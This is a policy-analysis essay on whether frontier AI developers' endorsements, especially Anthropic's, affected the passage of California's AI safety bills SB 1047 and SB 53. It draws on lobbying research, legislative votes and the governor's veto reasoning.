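An endorsement helps the governor respond to critics. If they say the law will drive AI companies out of the state, the governor can reply that one of those companies asked for it. If a company later leaves, the governor has someone to share the blame with. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* describes a similar case in health care, where the wide range of groups that opposed the Republican repeal bill in 2017 may have provided political cover for the senators whose votes defeated it.

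A company can inform a governor in a private meeting, but it can provide political cover only in public. A developer with thousands of employees in the state offers more protection against the charge of driving business away than one with a small office there. The governor can also get cover elsewhere, perhaps from a panel of respected experts or a large majority in the legislature. A company's endorsement is most likely to be necessary when those substitutes are missing.

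### What studies of lobbying have found

All three channels depend on business opposition being a serious obstacle. If companies usually get their way, advocates can hardly win without them, but if companies often lose, their endorsement is more likely to be helpful than necessary.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) comes closest to the first view. They assembled 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared these outcomes with the preferences of average citizens, well-off citizens and major interest groups. After accounting for the other two, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect. Business groups and mass-membership groups both had some influence, but the estimate for business groups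 was nearly twice as large. These findings are a good reason to expect a company's support to help, but they cover federal policy across many subjects. They don't show whether a particular bill needed business support or would have passed anyway.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and interviewed the lobbyists and officials who worked on them. According to Hojnacki, Leech and Summary (2011), the book concluded that interest groups' resources did not very reliably predict who won, and that inequality between groups showed up earlier, in which issues got onto the agenda. Most often, the status quo survived. For state AI bills, these findings imply that money alone would not let developers dictate the outcome. But opponents only had to prevent change, because before 2025 the status quo was no frontier AI law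 at all.

Dür and his colleagues found a less expected result in Europe. They interviewed the officials responsible for 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission had made between 2008 and 2010. On 112 disputed issues, the officials placed each group's preferred policy, the final outcome, and what would have happened without a law on a scale from 0 to 100. On car tire noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no reduction in the existing limits (0), while environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tires (100). The final limits of 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the tire's width, were three quarters of the way toward the environmental groups' position.

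Across all the issues, 65 percent of citizen groups and 39 percent of business groups gained ground compared with having no law, while 12 percent of citizen groups and 44 percent of business groups lost ground. Business did better when there was little conflict between groups, and when the European Parliament had only a consulting role. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen again found that business was no more influential than other interests.

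Whether advocates won depends on whether the outcome is compared with their preferred policy or with having no law. On a scale where no law was 0 and citizen groups' preferred policy was 100, business's preferred policy on the typical issue was 27 and the outcome was 50. The outcome was much closer to what business wanted, 23 points away compared with 50 for citizen groups. But having no law would have been 27 points from business's preferred policy and 100 from citizen groups', so business gained only 4 points and citizen groups gained 50. Measured by gains over having no law, a state AI law that developers had heavily diluted would still count as a win for the advocates.

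The European success rate also may not apply to American states, for two reasons. First, the Commission avoids proposing laws that it expects to fail, and only 8 of its 125 proposals under the ordinary procedure in 2008 lapsed or were withdrawn. State legislators introduce many bills that have little chance of passing. Second, the European study begins once a proposal exists, so it leaves out any influence that business had on what the Commission chose to propose. Dür and colleagues say that they measured success rather than influence, and that success may be due to luck.

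An AI company's endorsement may also help a bill backed by a safety group by making its supporters more varied. Geoffrey Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to consider those with support from many different industries and causes. The size of a coalition didn't help, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Lorenz thinks committee chairs treat varied support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. The pattern was stronger when control of the federal government was split between the parties, whereas one party controlled the state government in California, New York and Illinois when each passed its AI law.

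In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions had more success on issues that attracted many lobbyists and less success on issues that attracted few. Working with dissimilar partners takes effort and risks a group's reputation, and Junk argues that members have more reason to accept this when competition is intense. The state AI bills attracted enough groups to resemble the issues on which diverse coalitions did better, but a technical amendment that only a few people follow would not.

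A similar pattern appeared in federal agencies. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed rules and found that agencies favored recommendations from organizationally diverse coalitions, but not those from business-dominated coalitions. An AI company may therefore add more influence to a coalition of civil society groups than to a coalition of other companies.

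The California study by Cohen, Struthers and colleagues is the closest match. They examined 1,914 State Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on areas affected by climate change, and counted the organizations that wrote letters of support. Their index of diversity combined the number of letters with the variety of the writers, and gave less weight to groups that lobbied heavily. A bill's predicted chance of getting through committee rose from about 52 percent when the index was near the bottom of its range to about 84 percent when it was near the top. The effect disappeared when ten or more major lobbying groups also wrote in support.

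Even this finding is weak evidence about the effect of a single developer. Cohen and colleagues measured variety with what they call an effective number of types, which is one divided by the sum of each type's squared share. Suppose 30 groups support a bill, ten each from labor, civil society and AI safety. The effective number is 3. If a frontier developer joins them, it rises only to about 3.2. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores the power of any particular group, and that one organization, such as the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, might make a big difference to a bill. They suggest that other methods are better suited to studying such effects.

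About 41 percent of the bills they studied failed in committee, and only 3 percent got through committee and then failed to reach or win a floor vote. SB 1047, California's first major frontier AI bill, got past all of those stages in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the statistical research on coalitions therefore covers stages that SB 1047 had already passed, and the effect of an endorsement that helped by reassuring a governor would not show up in that research.

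## The California bill that was vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California legislature in August 2024, although most of the large developers opposed it and no company had formally endorsed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Advocates therefore didn't need an endorsement to get the bill through the legislature, but it is less clear whether one would have won Newsom's signature.

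### What the bill required

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit. The first two later sponsored SB 53.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

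The penalties were also heavier. In the June version, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent developing the model, excluding labor, and a later one up to 30 percent. If that spending came to $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) summarizes the final text, which also required annual independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents to the attorney general. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models within the state government. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

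### Most developers against, and Elon Musk in favor

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill and saying that it supported federal regulation. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta had also written to him with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta lets other developers download its models and build on them, and feared the bill would discourage this. Meta's state policy manager told editors in a meeting that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix," according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

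Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote, he called it a "tough call" but posted that California "should probably pass" the bill. So at least one person in charge of a frontier developer backed SB 1047. It is less clear whether xAI endorsed it, because Musk was giving his own opinion and cited the risk to the public, not what compliance would involve for his company. He also wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. A governor who knew that had less reason to treat his support as a reluctant company's admission that the bill was workable.

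### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic at first opposed the bill as written. On July 23, 2024, it sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The company promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. If the legislature made only some of them, the company said it "may or may not" support the result.

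Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the state to make companies publish a safety protocol and to punish them for lying about it, but to let them decide what the protocol contained. If a catastrophe did happen, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company was liable.

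The committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 15, with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares some of the company's requests with the result.

| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Dropped, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Confine enforcement before any harm mainly to publication and honesty | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
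| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in its liability | Adopted |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Adopted |
| Drop the customer checks for companies that rent out computing power | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted to Anthropic's satisfaction |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents | Not adopted, though SB 53 later set a 15-day deadline |

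One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the amendments might make the bill more likely to pass. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill, and said the amendments appeased a couple of leading AI companies without helping academic institutions or open-source developers.

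In its second letter, which Dario Amodei sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could probably manage the burden of compliance, and said its earlier worries about innovation were "greatly reduced". But it still disliked the short reporting deadline and feared that the state might use its remaining powers too aggressively.

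Amodei's letter fell short of an endorsement because he never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He set out pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision, and offered advice on regulation "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Musk's post was closer to an endorsement. Anthropic's July promise didn't oblige it to endorse the bill, since lawmakers had made only some of the changes. According to Fortune (2024), the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the final proposal.

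Still, Newsom learned from the letter that Anthropic could probably comply, which is much of what an endorsement would have conveyed. But the letter didn't give him the political cover of a company publicly asking him to sign.

### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. All three votes came before Anthropic's first letter. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the full Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, after the August amendments. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy.

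The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine even though the bill had become milder in most respects. One plausible reason is that the opposition organized late. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she hadn't expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). OpenAI's letter came two weeks after hers. The 32–1 vote is therefore weak evidence of how the bill would have done against a full industry campaign. The August votes are better evidence, and the advocates won both comfortably.

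Legislators had other ways to judge whether the bill was workable. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told members that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasized in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. This seems to have been enough to reassure most legislators.

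The amendments may have mattered more to lawmakers than any company's support. Wicks, who had received Anthropic's requests, said after her committee's vote that lawmakers wanted guardrails that wouldn't stifle innovation, and she voted for the bill on the floor. The August votes show that advocates could pass the amended bill despite opposition from most of the industry, but they don't show that the original would have passed the Assembly.

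Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override the veto.

### Newsom's reasons and the campaign for a veto

Newsom was under pressure from his own party as well as from business. On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked him to veto the bill if it passed. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the criticism from Pelosi and other federal officials as a blow to the bill's prospects.

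The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was a prominent opponent. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. Newsom had already said that he didn't want to overregulate the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024).

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected most of all that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, rather than by how dangerous they were. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted a solution based on evidence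 about how AI systems were developing.

Some of Newsom's veto message closely resembled what opponents had told him. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), in a letter to the Assembly speaker copied to Newsom, said the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" and that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. Newsom likewise demanded "empirical evidence and science". He shared their concern about innovation too, and opened the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him in similar terms, saying the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's position at risk (CalChamber (2024)).

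Newsom disagreed with OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber and the members of Congress on other points. They all wanted to leave the subject mainly to the federal government, but he said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act, and that the state couldn't wait until a major catastrophe happened. Opponents mostly said that SB 1047 demanded too much, while his objection to its size threshold, taken literally, would justify covering more models. Anthropic had told him that the threshold had the advantage of largely exempting smaller companies.

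The overlap between Newsom's veto message and opponents' arguments doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind. He may have reached the same conclusions independently, or decided on a veto for other reasons and then used the opponents' best arguments. A veto message is a public justification, so it is weak evidence of how a governor reached the decision. Newsom doesn't mention any company's position on the bill in his message.

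### Would an endorsement have saved the bill?

A frontier developer's endorsement could have addressed Newsom's concern about innovation, because a developer can credibly say that it is able to comply and will stay in California. An endorsement could have done little about his objection that the bill overlooked dangerous small models. If that objection was his real reason for the veto, only a different bill would have satisfied him.

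The effect of an endorsement would also have depended on which companies gave it. An endorsement from Anthropic alone would have added little to what Newsom already knew, since he had Amodei's letter for more than five weeks before the veto. It would have given him more political cover, but OpenAI, Google and Meta would still have opposed the bill. The members of Congress would probably still have opposed it too, since the amendments that brought Anthropic most of the way to support had not changed their position. Four days after the committee vote, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the amendments had greatly improved the bill, but they still opposed it.

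Support from all the large developers would have been a much stronger argument for signing, because it would have undercut the claim that the bill endangered the state's AI industry. But they were unlikely to support the text that reached Newsom. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed SB 53 a year later, criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic's full endorsement might have made a signature more likely, but it probably wouldn't have been enough.

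The case shows that a strong bill could pass the California legislature without a developer's formal endorsement, although accommodating one developer may have helped. It can't show that Governor Newsom needed an endorsement to sign the bill, because he might also have vetoed it if he disliked the bill itself. Signing SB 1047 without an endorsement would have disproved the claim that he needed one.

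Anthropic's endorsement also could not realistically have changed while the bill stayed the same. To be sure of the company's support, Wiener would have had to make every change it wanted, including further limits on enforcement, and Newsom might have signed that milder bill with or without the endorsement. Comparing the bill with SB 53 doesn't isolate the endorsement's effect either, because by the time Newsom signed SB 53, the text was milder, an expert group he had convened after the veto had made its recommendations, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

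## Whether Anthropic's endorsement carried SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. By then the Senate and three Assembly committees had approved versions of the bill, and its wording had been final for three days. The endorsement could therefore have affected Newsom's decision but not the text. It may have made him more comfortable about signing, but little in the public record suggests that he would have vetoed the bill without it.

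### How a narrow bill became a transparency law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. The version that the Senate passed on May 28 only protected employees of AI developers who reported critical risks and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The marked-up versions of the bill contain no duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents until July. The Senate's 37–0 vote therefore doesn't show that the final bill could have passed without an endorsement, because senators had not yet voted on the parts that would burden developers the most.

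Wiener added those parts after the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report on June 17. Newsom had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They recommended more transparency about developers' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, third-party assessments and stronger whistleblower protections, but they didn't endorse any bill.

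Three weeks later, Wiener amended SB 53 to require safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. On July 16 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill and strengthened it further by requiring yearly audits from 2030 and making developers disclose whether they could shut down their own models. The committee also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller start-ups.

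The table follows the bill from there, using the dates and votes in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | – |
| May 28 | Senate passes the narrow version | 37–0 |
| June 17 | Working group publishes its final report | – |
| July 8 | Wiener adds the transparency duties | – |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee approves the bill and adds audits | 10–0 |
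| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–1 |
| September 2 | Revised text drops the audits | – |
| September 5 | Assembly makes the last amendments | – |
| September 8 | Anthropic endorses the bill | – |
| September 11 | Privacy committee approves the final text | 12–1 |
| September 12 | Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| September 13 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |
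| September 29 | Newsom signs it | – |

Two committees approved the transparency duties before any frontier developer had endorsed SB 53. The final votes came after Anthropic's endorsement, but the majorities were similar to those for SB 1047, a much stricter bill that the legislature had passed a year earlier without any developer's formal endorsement. So the legislature would almost certainly have passed SB 53 without Anthropic's support.

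Anthropic's letter may still have won some votes. Committee staff quoted Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, as the argument in favor in their floor analysis of the September 2 text, but quoted only Anthropic in their analysis of the final text. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses continued to quote Secure AI Project and left Anthropic out of its list of supporters, last checked on September 9. SB 53 received 11 more votes in favor than SB 1047 in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate.

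This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's letter persuaded some Assembly members. An election had changed the membership of both chambers, the new bill was milder, and senators could have learned of the endorsement elsewhere. Even without those 11 votes, the bill would have passed the Assembly easily.

### What the legislature cut in September

The last changes appeared in two steps, on September 2 and September 5. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these changes for the September 11 hearing, and the marked-up versions show roughly when each one appeared. The model weights mentioned in the table are the numerical values a model learns in training.

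| Subject | Version approved in July | Final version | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | September 2 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million | September 2 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | By September 5 |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks | September 5 |
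| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general can issue regulations | Department of Technology can only advise the legislature | September 5 |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state | September 5 |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury | September 5 |
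| Safety framework | Describes procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | September 5 |

The legislature also excused false statements that a developer had made reasonably and in good faith, overrode local rules on the same risks, and dropped the duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down its models. Employees outside the safety roles kept California's general protection for reporting violations of law, including SB 53. That protection doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

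A few changes made the bill stricter. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold now had to publish a short report on each new model, and large developers had to review their frameworks every year. Between July and September, the legislature also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

All of these changes came before Anthropic's endorsement, and LegiScan lists no later amendments. It is harder to find out who asked for them. At the September 11 hearing, Wiener told the committee that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said the final round resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Neither linked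 a particular cut to any company.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, tried to find out who was involved. Wiener told its reporter that he couldn't recall the details, and his spokesperson later said the office couldn't name the people or organizations. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener. In the letters, opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode, said AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team on this point because they feared insiders would reveal trade secrets or publicly embarrass them.

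Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with the trade association TechNet and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" before publicly supporting the bill. Anthropic therefore took part in some way before the text was final, but its assistance could have been anything from correcting definitions to requesting the cuts.

Anthropic's statements are mixed evidence of whether it wanted the changes to SB 53. In 2024 it had asked Wiener to narrow SB 1047's whistleblower protections, so it may have welcomed the same change in SB 53. But its endorsement called for developers to disclose more detail about their tests and safeguards, and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The September 5 amendments had just weakened the bill on both points. Either Anthropic had not wanted those cuts, or it was publicly requesting provisions it had not insisted on in private.

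### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, but none of them appears as a supporter or opponent on the committee's September list for SB 53, and the July analysis named only trade associations as opponents. So by mid-July, more than seven weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the three companies were not formally opposing it. At that point, the committee was about to add an audit requirement.

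The companies kept lobbying while staying publicly silent. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published days before Anthropic's endorsement, reported that companies were quietly pushing back, mostly in meetings at Wiener's office. They complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in August, asking California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal safety agreement in place of its own requirements. The final law lets the state accept equivalent federal standards, but not the European code.

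Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener at the hearing why the large platforms weren't taking a position. He replied that he couldn't speak for them.

The associations remained opposed after both the concessions and the endorsement. The committee's September list of opponents included the groups that had opposed the bill since July, along with associations for business software, consumer technology and Los Angeles businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for his amendments but asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, a limit on developers' responsibility for models that others had modified, and no special whistleblower rules for a single industry. The legislature granted none of these requests in full.

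After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. KQED quoted no statement from OpenAI or Google. Ahmad Thomas, who led the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, said the group would keep working with the governor and legislators to prevent undue burdens on companies. Meta's praise came too late to help the bill pass and is best described as acquiescence.

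The other developers changed their positions more than Anthropic did between SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53. Anthropic had already told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 but took no public position on SB 53. If Newsom's main worry was a fight with the state's leading AI companies, their silence may have reassured him more than Anthropic's support did.

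### Why Newsom signed this bill and not the last one

Of the steps in SB 53's passage, Newsom's decision to sign could most plausibly have depended on Anthropic's endorsement. He had vetoed Wiener's 2024 bill, so a good explanation has to identify something that changed. Wiener was again the author, two of the three sponsors were the same, and there was still no federal law. Those conditions may have been necessary both times, but they can't by themselves explain why Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the earlier one.

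The concessions are an obvious difference. SB 53 had neither SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models nor its shutdown requirement.

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only large models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The trade associations pointed this out in their September letter. Newsom signed anyway, which suggests that the objection wasn't decisive, or that he minded the narrow coverage less when the law required so little of the companies it covered. Either explanation suggests that the concessions mattered considerably to his decision.

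The administration's part in the negotiations supports the same conclusion. Newsom's staff helped settle the wording before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and a governor has less reason to veto a bill his office has revised. Their involvement didn't commit him to signing, and the sponsors didn't assume it did. After the bill passed, a coalition of more than 20 groups was still urging him to approve it.

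The working group is the other major difference. Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence, and now he had recommendations from experts he had chosen. Li's role was especially useful because she had opposed SB 1047, which made her group's support for transparency rules unexpected, much as a developer's endorsement would be. That support came almost three months before Anthropic's. Cuéllar became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer only after Newsom had signed the bill.

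The bill's supporters relied heavily on the group. In a letter quoted by legislative staff, Secure AI Project matched SB 53 to four of the group's recommendations, on safety protocols, reports about new models, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The group's report can explain why these duties entered the bill in July, but not the September cuts. The legislature removed the audits and the special protection for contractors, although the report had emphasized independent evaluation and recommended protecting contractors as well as employees.

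The sponsors' campaign mattered in the legislature. More than 50 organizations registered support, including the state's labor federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology. Only nine registered as opponents or asked for further changes. But the sponsors had also built a broad coalition for SB 1047, and that coalition had failed to persuade Newsom.

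Before SB 53 could require anything of developers, its supporters had to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Encode AI (2025) said it had helped organize five open letters against the moratorium, which together represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Wiener announced his July amendments eight days after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Events in Congress also gave the bill's supporters a new argument. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, cited both the moratorium's defeat and federal inaction as reasons for California to act immediately.

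The moratorium on state AI laws would probably have blocked SB 53 or left it unenforceable, so defeating it was nearly essential. But the defeat didn't oblige Newsom to sign the bill. He had already accepted in 2024 that California might need its own law, so continued inaction in Congress wasn't an entirely new reason to sign.

Newsom also had political considerations that none of these explanations fully covers. Transformer noted that polls showed his Democratic constituents had little trust in AI developers, and that he might want a reputation for standing up to large technology companies if he ran for president. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, stressed the opposite pressure, saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". In August, Meta had created a political spending group for California, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder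 Greg Brockman had backed another group that opposed AI regulation.

### How much the endorsement could have added

Anthropic's endorsement could have helped Newsom most by easing the fear that he was driving AI companies away. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and it wrote in its letter that the bill would create "a level playing field" for companies that already disclosed their safety practices. But Newsom could also cite the working group, the large majorities in the legislature and the silence of the biggest developers, so he had political cover even without Anthropic.

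A forecast made just before the endorsement gives a rough limit on its importance. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. If that was the bill's chance without an endorsement, and Anthropic's support then made its success certain, the probability that the endorsement was necessary is:

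(1 − 0.75) / 1 = 0.25

This estimate could be too low, because Ball may already have allowed for a possible developer endorsement. Suppose he thought an endorsement was 50 percent likely and would guarantee success. His 75 percent forecast would then imply a 50 percent chance of success without one (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%). The probability of necessity would rise to 0.5. Under each set of assumptions, the true figure is probably lower, because an endorsement doesn't guarantee the governor's signature.

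Ball made his forecast before he knew the result, and as a critic of Wiener's earlier bill he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the new one's prospects. It was still one person's judgment and could be wrong, but anyone who thinks the endorsement was probably decisive needs a reason to believe the bill was in much more trouble than he thought.

The hearing offers a small clue that Anthropic's endorsement didn't carry SB 53. Emily Pappas, a lobbyist for Anthropic, stated the company's support in a single sentence, and nobody on the committee asked her about it. When Dixon asked how members could be sure that the bill wouldn't stifle innovation, Wiener described its light requirements, its protection of trade secrets and the benefits of CalCompute. He didn't mention that a frontier developer had endorsed the bill three days earlier, though that was an obvious answer. He may have assumed that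 members knew about the endorsement, but he evidently didn't think his case depended on it.

Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar choice the following week, when it was trying to persuade Newsom. Its press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quoted eight supporters, including AI researchers, start-up founders and the heads of civil society groups. The release mentioned Anthropic's voluntary safety commitments and the company's reporting on its models' growing capabilities, but not its endorsement of the bill. If the office had believed that Newsom was waiting for a developer's approval, it would probably have mentioned the endorsement. But it may have left the endorsement out to avoid the impression that an AI company had written its own law.

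### What the participants said about the cause

None of the main participants publicly claimed that the endorsement had secured the law. Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. Wiener thanked him for convening the working group, helping to refine the bill and signing it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, claimed only that the company had influenced the negotiations and the bill's content, saying it was proud to have worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table" and develop practical safeguards.

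The sponsors emphasized their own work. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign that the group led with Wiener, Encode and Secure AI Project. Olle thanked a broad coalition of allies but didn't mention Anthropic. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group was proud to have worked with Wiener and Newsom.

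Statements made on the day of a signing are poor evidence of why a bill was signed, because everyone has partners to thank. Anthropic's restraint in claiming credit is slightly better evidence, since a company that wants a reputation for supporting regulation would benefit from being seen to have rescued the bill, though Clark may have thought it tactless to make that claim.

The evidence suggests that SB 53's passage probably didn't depend on Anthropic's endorsement. The legislature didn't need it, and Newsom had other good reasons to sign. A private record of his decision could change this conclusion, but none is public.

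Companies had more influence over the bill's content than over its passage, although the endorsement can't have changed the text. Committee staff wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and Gandhi described direct pressure from AI companies. In July, Wiener had also invited several developers to suggest improvements, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. He may have been more willing to accept the cuts because he hoped to win Anthropic's support, or because he hoped to win Newsom's.

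Some of the bill's supporters felt that those negotiations had removed much of what they wanted from it. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, had supported an early draft but found the narrower protections concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

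### What the law changed in its first year

Nearly everyone involved had described SB 53 as writing existing practice into law. Anthropic pointed to its own published safety policy and to similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Secure AI Project wrote that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. The sponsors had a reason to play down the burden while seeking votes, but the legislature made a similar finding in the law itself. It found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though some did not report consistently or fully enough.

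SB 53 did create several duties that voluntary policies had not. Developers now have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Large developers must also give employees in safety roles an anonymous way to raise concerns. A company that breaks its own safety framework can now face a penalty, when before it mainly risked bad publicity.

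The law still lets a developer weaken its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argued that competition could otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, so the law's main benefit might be to discourage them from doing so quietly. That effect would be difficult to observe and even harder to attribute to a particular law.

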